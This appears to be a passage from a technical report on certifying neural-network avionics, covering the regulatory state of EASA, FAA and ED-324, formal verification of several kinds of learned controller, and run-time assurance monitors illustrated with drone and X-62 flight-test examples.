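The presentation does not mention formal methods. A solver's proof could serve as evidence when developers verify the trained model, and DO-333 already covers proofs about the software that implements the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA is exploring formal analysis of networks as a possible means of compliance. For now, an applicant who relied on proofs would need the authority's agreement on which proofs count as evidence and how to qualify the solver.

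The standard, ED-324, is not yet published. The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then held its own consultation from August to mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but the target in the annual report was the third quarter. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to the middle of 2027. That delay affects applicants because worked examples would help them most with their first project.

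EASA and the FAA both have reservations about the draft standard. EASA needs the standard in time for its own rulemaking, and its first proposal already refers to the draft. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the finished one.

### How the FAA's approach differs from EASA's

EASA began with general objectives that it intends to apply to individual products. The FAA started later and prefers to derive general guidance from individual products. An advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on AI assurance, and the agency released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024, according to FAA slides (2024).

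The FAA's AI roadmap tells applicants to use existing rules wherever they are adequate. It separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and the FAA plans to approve learned AI first. The roadmap warns against treating AI as a person, because its designers remain accountable. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) points out that the roadmap excludes ethics, whereas EASA regards ethics as part of trustworthiness.

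Another of its principles is to gain experience where the risk is lower, for instance on uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu flies on uncrewed aircraft, but that alone does not make it a lower-risk application, because the intruder it has to avoid may be an airliner carrying passengers.

The FAA has told industry in meetings that it expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list and define them. The last column applies them to a network that copies the reference table.

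| Characteristic | Meaning | Evidence for a compressed table |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | how closely the output matches the expected output in the data | agreement rates and cost errors at every grid point |
| Behaviour | outputs inside and outside the design domain | proofs inside the domain, and code that rejects other inputs |
| Expected error | statistical error when the model is in use | errors weighted by how often each state occurs in traffic |
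| Level of confidence | how good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | an exact count on the grid, and an estimate for real traffic |
| Sensitivity | change in output when the input changes slightly | limits on changes in cost, and a map of the boundaries between advisories |
| Data completeness | coverage of the valid inputs by the data | the full grid, with an argument about the space between its points |

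This approach suits a compressed table well, because most of the evidence concerns the finished network and a second team could reproduce it. The hardest entries depend on real traffic, which the table holds no information about. The FAA's terms also need care, because the agency calls a model's output unintended when the input lies outside the design domain. A wrong turn inside the domain would count as an error in precision, though reviewers applying DO-178C might well call it an unintended function.

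The FAA has also funded research on possible methods. With Daedalean, it studied a network that guides small aircraft to a runway, and used the project to assess the W-shaped process for future FAA policy (AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work done between 2021 and 2024. It identifies collision avoidance as a promising application and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. This recommendation goes further than the roadmap, which calls for new methods only where existing ones clearly fail. The report also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned component in flight and switches to a simpler system when necessary.

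### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a more radical alternative for software that existing standards do not fit. Instead of meeting dozens of objectives, an applicant would argue that the product has three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what the aircraft actually needs.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined in all foreseeable operating conditions.
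- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

RESSAC, from which the Damour group takes its notation, contributed to this work, and its assurance cases suit the properties well. For ACAS Xu, the box-by-box proof supports correctness. Intent is the weakest part of the case and is supported by the argument that authorities have recognised the table. Innocuity would cover matters such as the network giving ordinary-looking answers to impossible distances.

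*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a hypothetical Level A function. After touchdown, networks use images from three cameras to estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre of the runway, and other systems then steer it. The researchers had already applied the method to a Level D function and wanted a harder test. They consider the results promising but want further work on robustness and practicality.

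The study tests the structure of the argument more than the evidence. Paul and colleagues assigned Level A for research purposes and gave zero weight to the maturity of existing verification evidence when choosing among possible functions. The FAA sponsored the report, which carries a disclaimer that it is not FAA policy. An applicant could reuse its arguments but not cite it as an accepted means of compliance.

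Alternative development-assurance methods may become easier to propose. EASA and the FAA have developed an Abstraction Layer, which EUROCAE describes as the criteria that any such method must satisfy. An applicant could use these criteria to argue that an assurance case provides as much confidence as meeting the usual objectives.

### What authorities have approved so far

The furthest documented step is the FAA's agreement with Collins on the Level D cruise-altitude network. The agreement rests on the network's documented design, data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network received no relief from the normal requirements on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger system. However, agreement on a method is not certification, and there is no public record of an authority certifying a neural network for an airborne function at any level.

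EASA may have granted formal approvals without publicizing them. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first ones by the end of that year, but no published approval confirms this. The systems that Ryan saw featured at EASA's September 2026 conference were competition finalists, chosen from 50 submissions. One was a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options and leaves the decision to the pilot.

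An applicant with a neural ACAS Xu at Level B could not use two of the possible routes, because EASA's initial policy excludes Levels A and B and ED-324 goes no higher than Level C. The FAA's issue papers are the most likely route. The roadmap recommends starting with low-criticality functions, but the FAA decides case by case and, as far as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its policy, has set no upper limit on criticality. FAA approval would not be enough in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that until the two authorities align their methods, applicants may have to do much of the certification work twice, which could make a learned component too expensive to be worth deploying.

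## Certifying learned controllers that have no reference table

Most of the evidence for a neural ACAS Xu depends on features of the problem that other learned controllers may lack. A developer who wants to use the same method for another controller should first check whether five of these features are present.

| What ACAS Xu has | What a developer loses without it |
|---|---|
| A complete reference that authorities recognise | agreement rates, the cost of each mistake, and a requirement for every state |
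| Few inputs, each with a known range | exhaustive tests, and proofs that cover the whole design domain |
| A finite grid | exact error counts, so every claim about untested inputs needs a proof or an estimate |
| A small network that does not change in flight | quick proofs, tight timing limits, and confidence that the tested network is the one in use |
| A fallback small enough to store | a correct answer for the states where the network fails |

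Losing the reference matters most, but an algorithm can serve as the reference instead of a table. In a session hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace presented a method for networks that approximate a function of a few bounded inputs. The developer divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. The method could suit a network that replaces a slow algorithm, because the algorithm gives the right answer for any input. The developer would still have to calculate the range of the algorithm's answers over each region, which is hard if the algorithm is complicated.

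*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that NASA flew a controller from 2006 to 2008 whose neural network kept learning in flight. When control surfaces failed, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch response to occasional rolling oscillations induced by the pilot's corrections. Test results from before take-off are valid for such a network only until it first adjusts itself. In 2009 NASA began a new project aimed at simpler adaptive controllers and thorough verification.

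### How the number of inputs limits checking

A grid with 40 values per input has 40ᵈ points for a controller with d inputs. For the times below, we assume 20 microseconds per decision, about what Christensen and colleagues measured for HCAS. For the table sizes, we assume one byte per point.

| Inputs | Grid points | Time to check them all | Size of a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64,000 | 1.3 seconds | 64 kB |
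| 6 | 4.1 billion | 23 hours | 4.1 GB |
| 12 | 17 billion billion | 11 million years | 17 billion GB |

Even a million processors would need 11 years for the last row. A coarser grid is not much help. With five values per input, a 12-input grid would have only 244 million points, but neighbouring headings would be 72 degrees apart.

Proofs do not need a grid, but they also get harder with more inputs, because solvers often have to split the input space into smaller regions. Cutting each of 12 input ranges into four pieces makes 16.8 million regions. The more basic problem is that a proof needs a property to prove, and without a reference table somebody has to find that property elsewhere.

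### A remaining-life estimator

Physics can supply some properties. EASA and Collins Aerospace tried this in ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a project that reported in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the example they used, a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. Nobody has a table of the correct remaining life for every possible set of sensor readings, but engineers know how a sensible estimate should behave.

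One such property is stability against small changes in the readings. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes a property of this kind for networks that stand in for other models. Take a test point X, a region Ω of inputs around it, and limits l and u on the output. The network f is stable there if

max( f(Z) − u, l − f(Z) ) ≤ 0 for every Z in Ω

Suppose the network predicts 200 hours at X and the limits are 190 and 210. If a solver shows that the network predicts between 193 and 208 hours for every input in Ω, the left side is at most max(208 − 210, 190 − 193) = −2, so the property holds.

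Another property is monotonicity, which means roughly that the estimate should not rise when an indicator of wear gets steadily worse. Collins also wrote "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges.

Solvers handle these properties well. Collins contributed three versions of the estimator to the annual solver competition, with stability checks that change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 seven tools settled all 62 checks, with 45 properties holding and 17 failing. A failure does not necessarily mean the network is at fault, because the bearing may really be in a different condition if 16 readings change by 40%.

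The results cover much less than the box-by-box proofs for ACAS Xu, because the stability and monotonicity checks apply only near particular test points. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* that they replaced properties of the whole input space with a representative set of local ones. They left the question of how much this replacement misses for future work.

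Satisfying the properties is also little evidence of accuracy. Kirov and Rollini (2024) class stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements in *Benchmark*. A network that predicted 200 hours for every bearing would be perfectly stable, and its estimate would never rise as wear increased. An if-then property might expose the error, but the main evidence of accuracy has to come from bearings whose actual life is known. That evidence may be enough for a maintenance aid, where a mechanic can inspect the part, but it would be weak for a controller that acts in flight.

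### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually learns in a simulator. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that the controller's only feedback is a reward and that it generates its own data while training, so there is no fixed data set. A reviewer therefore has no labelled examples to check for errors or gaps. The simulator takes the place of those examples, so the developer has to show that it represents real flight.

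A high reward does not show that the controller is safe. Suppose a collision-avoidance controller loses 1 point for each alert and 1,000 for each collision. A version that gives 2,000 fewer alerts and causes one more collision scores 1,000 points higher. The penalties behind the ACAS X tables involve the same kind of trade-off, but other engineers can recalculate the values in those tables. Many reinforcement-learning methods also produce value estimates, but these come from the same training process as the controller and may share its errors.

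The developer can sometimes recover a reference by using dynamic programming to solve the same problem on a grid, if the controller has only a few inputs and the simulator is an explicit model. With six inputs, the grid has about 4 billion states, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. The developer could then calculate how often the controller agrees with the reference and how much worse its action is each time it disagrees, as for ACAS Xu.

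With more inputs, the best substitute for comparison is probably a safety certificate. This is a function h of the state s that meets two conditions:

- if h(s) ≤ 0, the state s is within all the safety limits;
- if h(s) ≤ 0, then h(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ is the next state under the network's control.

If both conditions hold everywhere and the flight starts with h(s) ≤ 0, it stays within the limits at every later step. Teuber and colleagues' proof for vertical advisories uses the same reasoning, with a safe set derived by hand from the equations of motion. Here h can itself be a trained network, and the proof doesn't depend on how it was trained because a solver checks the finished function.

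Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind, built from control tasks with two to six state variables. Its developers combined the controller, the model of motion and the certificate into a single network, so an ordinary solver could check both conditions over the whole bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 checks in 2026, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

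These proofs hold only for the model of motion they use. In another benchmark, that model is a small network trained to approximate the motion of a quadrotor. A proof about that system guarantees nothing about a real quadrotor until someone bounds the difference between the two. Certificates also cover only safety, and a drone that stayed on the ground would satisfy most of them. Developers still need simulations to show that the controller does its job, and they need to check properties derived from hazards to catch faults like the one Marabou found in Boeing's collision-avoidance network.

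Regulatory guidance is also less developed for these controllers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's existing guidance does not fully address reinforcement learning, though the draft Issue 03 covers it. Recording the controller's decisions and training a second network on them would technically be supervised learning, but the second network would need the same evidence as the first, because the recorded decisions would be no more trustworthy than the controller that made them.

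### A vision-based landing system

A camera-based landing system can have frozen weights, but it lacks the other advantages of ACAS Xu. One image classifier in the solver competition has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 numbers as input. If each number has 256 possible values, the count of possible images has about 362,500 digits. Almost all of those images are noise, and specifying the rest is as hard as it was for Vidot and colleagues' runway detector.

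Solvers can still prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the answer. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained to make such proofs easier classified 83.54% of 32-by-32-pixel images correctly. A solver could guarantee a correct answer for 66.04% of images when every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. Even a complete set of these proofs would not cover the conditions that worry pilots, such as fog, glare or a wet runway, which can change pixels by far more than 2/255.

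Another approach is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. Researchers did this for a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs. A grid of 40 values per input would have only 2.56 million points, so exhaustive checks become possible again. However, the evidence covers only the images the generator can produce, and excludes any shadow or vehicle that never appears in them. Showing that the generator covers real camera images is the same kind of problem as the original one.

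Cofer suggests measuring the coverage of training data by scenario instead of by pixel, with a scripting language to describe scenes and software to render them. Reviewers could then check whether the data include low sun on a wet runway. This makes gaps easier to see, but a dozen scenario variables with 40 values each would again give 17 billion billion combinations, so developers would have to choose which ones to test.

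The system also needs a way to recognise images unlike those in its tests. Cima and colleagues call this an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Unlike the simple range check for ACAS Xu, a check on images is usually statistical and can itself be wrong. Ordinary code can catch some errors using simple physics. If the estimated position jumps 50 metres sideways between frames a tenth of a second apart, the aircraft would have to be moving sideways at 500 metres per second, so the code can reject the estimate, but it would miss a steady error of 50 metres.

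Cofer expects that complex networks cannot yet meet the objectives for the most critical functions, and would first use networks with a few numerical inputs for those functions. That seems right. For vision networks, much of the safety argument has to depend on the system around the network.

### Bounding the network with run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and switches control to a trusted backup when necessary. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture that Sha described in 2001, and engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft, as *GURU* (2026) recounts. The safety net for ACAS Xu is a special case in which the monitor only looks up the current state and the backup is the table's answer. In general, the backup must keep the aircraft safe but does not have to perform as well as the network, an asymmetry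 that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex.

Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. Before accepting a command u in state s, the monitor calculates R(s, u), the set of all states the aircraft could be in by the next check. It accepts the command only if

R(s, u) ⊆ S

and the aircraft also stays safe in the meantime. Otherwise the backup takes over at once, while the aircraft is still in S.

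Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The backup takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The drone travels 10 metres during the delay and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so it is in S if the wall is at least 60 metres away.

A monitor that switches at 60 metres is too late if it runs only once a second. At 61 metres it leaves the network in control. If the network then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, one second later the drone is 40 metres from the wall, moving at 22 metres per second, and needs 71.5 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 16 metres per second. The condition above gives the right threshold of 92.5 metres, which is the 21 metres the drone can travel before the next check plus the 71.5 metres it then needs to stop.

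An applicant would have to show that:

- the aircraft is in S when the network first takes control;
- R includes every state the aircraft can really reach, allowing for wind, sensor errors and delays;
- the backup keeps the aircraft safe from every state in S, for as long as it has control;
- the monitor, switch and backup always finish in time, and a fault in the network cannot disable them.

The aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269, whose 2017 edition Cofer lists among the tools for trustworthy machine learning. It surrounds the untrusted part, called the complex function, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The assurance effort goes into those surrounding parts. ASTM wrote the first edition for uncrewed aircraft and extended the standard to aircraft in general in 2021. The standard gives applicants a recognised structure, but they still have to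 supply the proofs for their own aircraft, and they can't count on a monitor to lower the assurance level that EASA requires of the network.

### When the backup cannot help

An airliner cannot stop in the air as a drone can, and for some functions there may be no simple action that is always safe. Flying straight on is a poor backup during a collision encounter. Six seconds before a collision, even the best turn may be too late, so the monitor has to act while the situation still looks harmless. Acting that early brings back the unnecessary manoeuvres that ACAS X was meant to reduce.

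The backup for a landing system would normally be to abandon the approach and climb away. This is safe for most of the descent but may not be late in the landing, when the aircraft is slow and little runway remains. The monitor must also detect when the network's position is wrong, and if it relies on the same camera, one blinded lens can cause errors in both. *GURU* makes a related point about nuclear plants, where systematic software faults affect every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. A second position source, such as satellite navigation, would solve the problem, but if it is accurate enough to land by, the aircraft may not need the network.

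A monitor can also switch too often. If it returns control to the network as soon as the aircraft is back in S, the network may repeat the command that caused the trouble, and control may pass back and forth every second. Designers can require a larger margin before the monitor hands control back, but the network is then used less.

### Demonstrations and flight tests

Collins demonstrated run-time assurance on a neural collision-avoidance planner. In the design Cofer describes, the network and a backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts the intruder's path and the ownship's path under both plans, then selects one. The team tested it with various encounters, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. The defective network is a good test because run-time assurance should not depend on the network performing well.

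The strongest recent flight evidence comes from a modified F-16, the X-62 VISTA. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 with a system that blends the pilot's commands smoothly with those of a backup controller. It uses control barrier functions, which in their basic form limit how fast a safety margin can shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where h is the remaining margin (here positive when the aircraft is safe) and α is a constant. With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above its minimum height could descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 100 feet above it only at 10. The pilot therefore feels a gradual limit instead of a sudden loss of control.

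The system passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. Even if the 14 had been independent random trials, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so the argument for safety has to rest mainly on the proofs. The untrusted commands also came from a person. In principle, the source doesn't matter to a monitor that checks only the commands and the aircraft's state. But a network can change its commands faster than a pilot can move the stick, so a developer would need to repeat the tests with a network in control.
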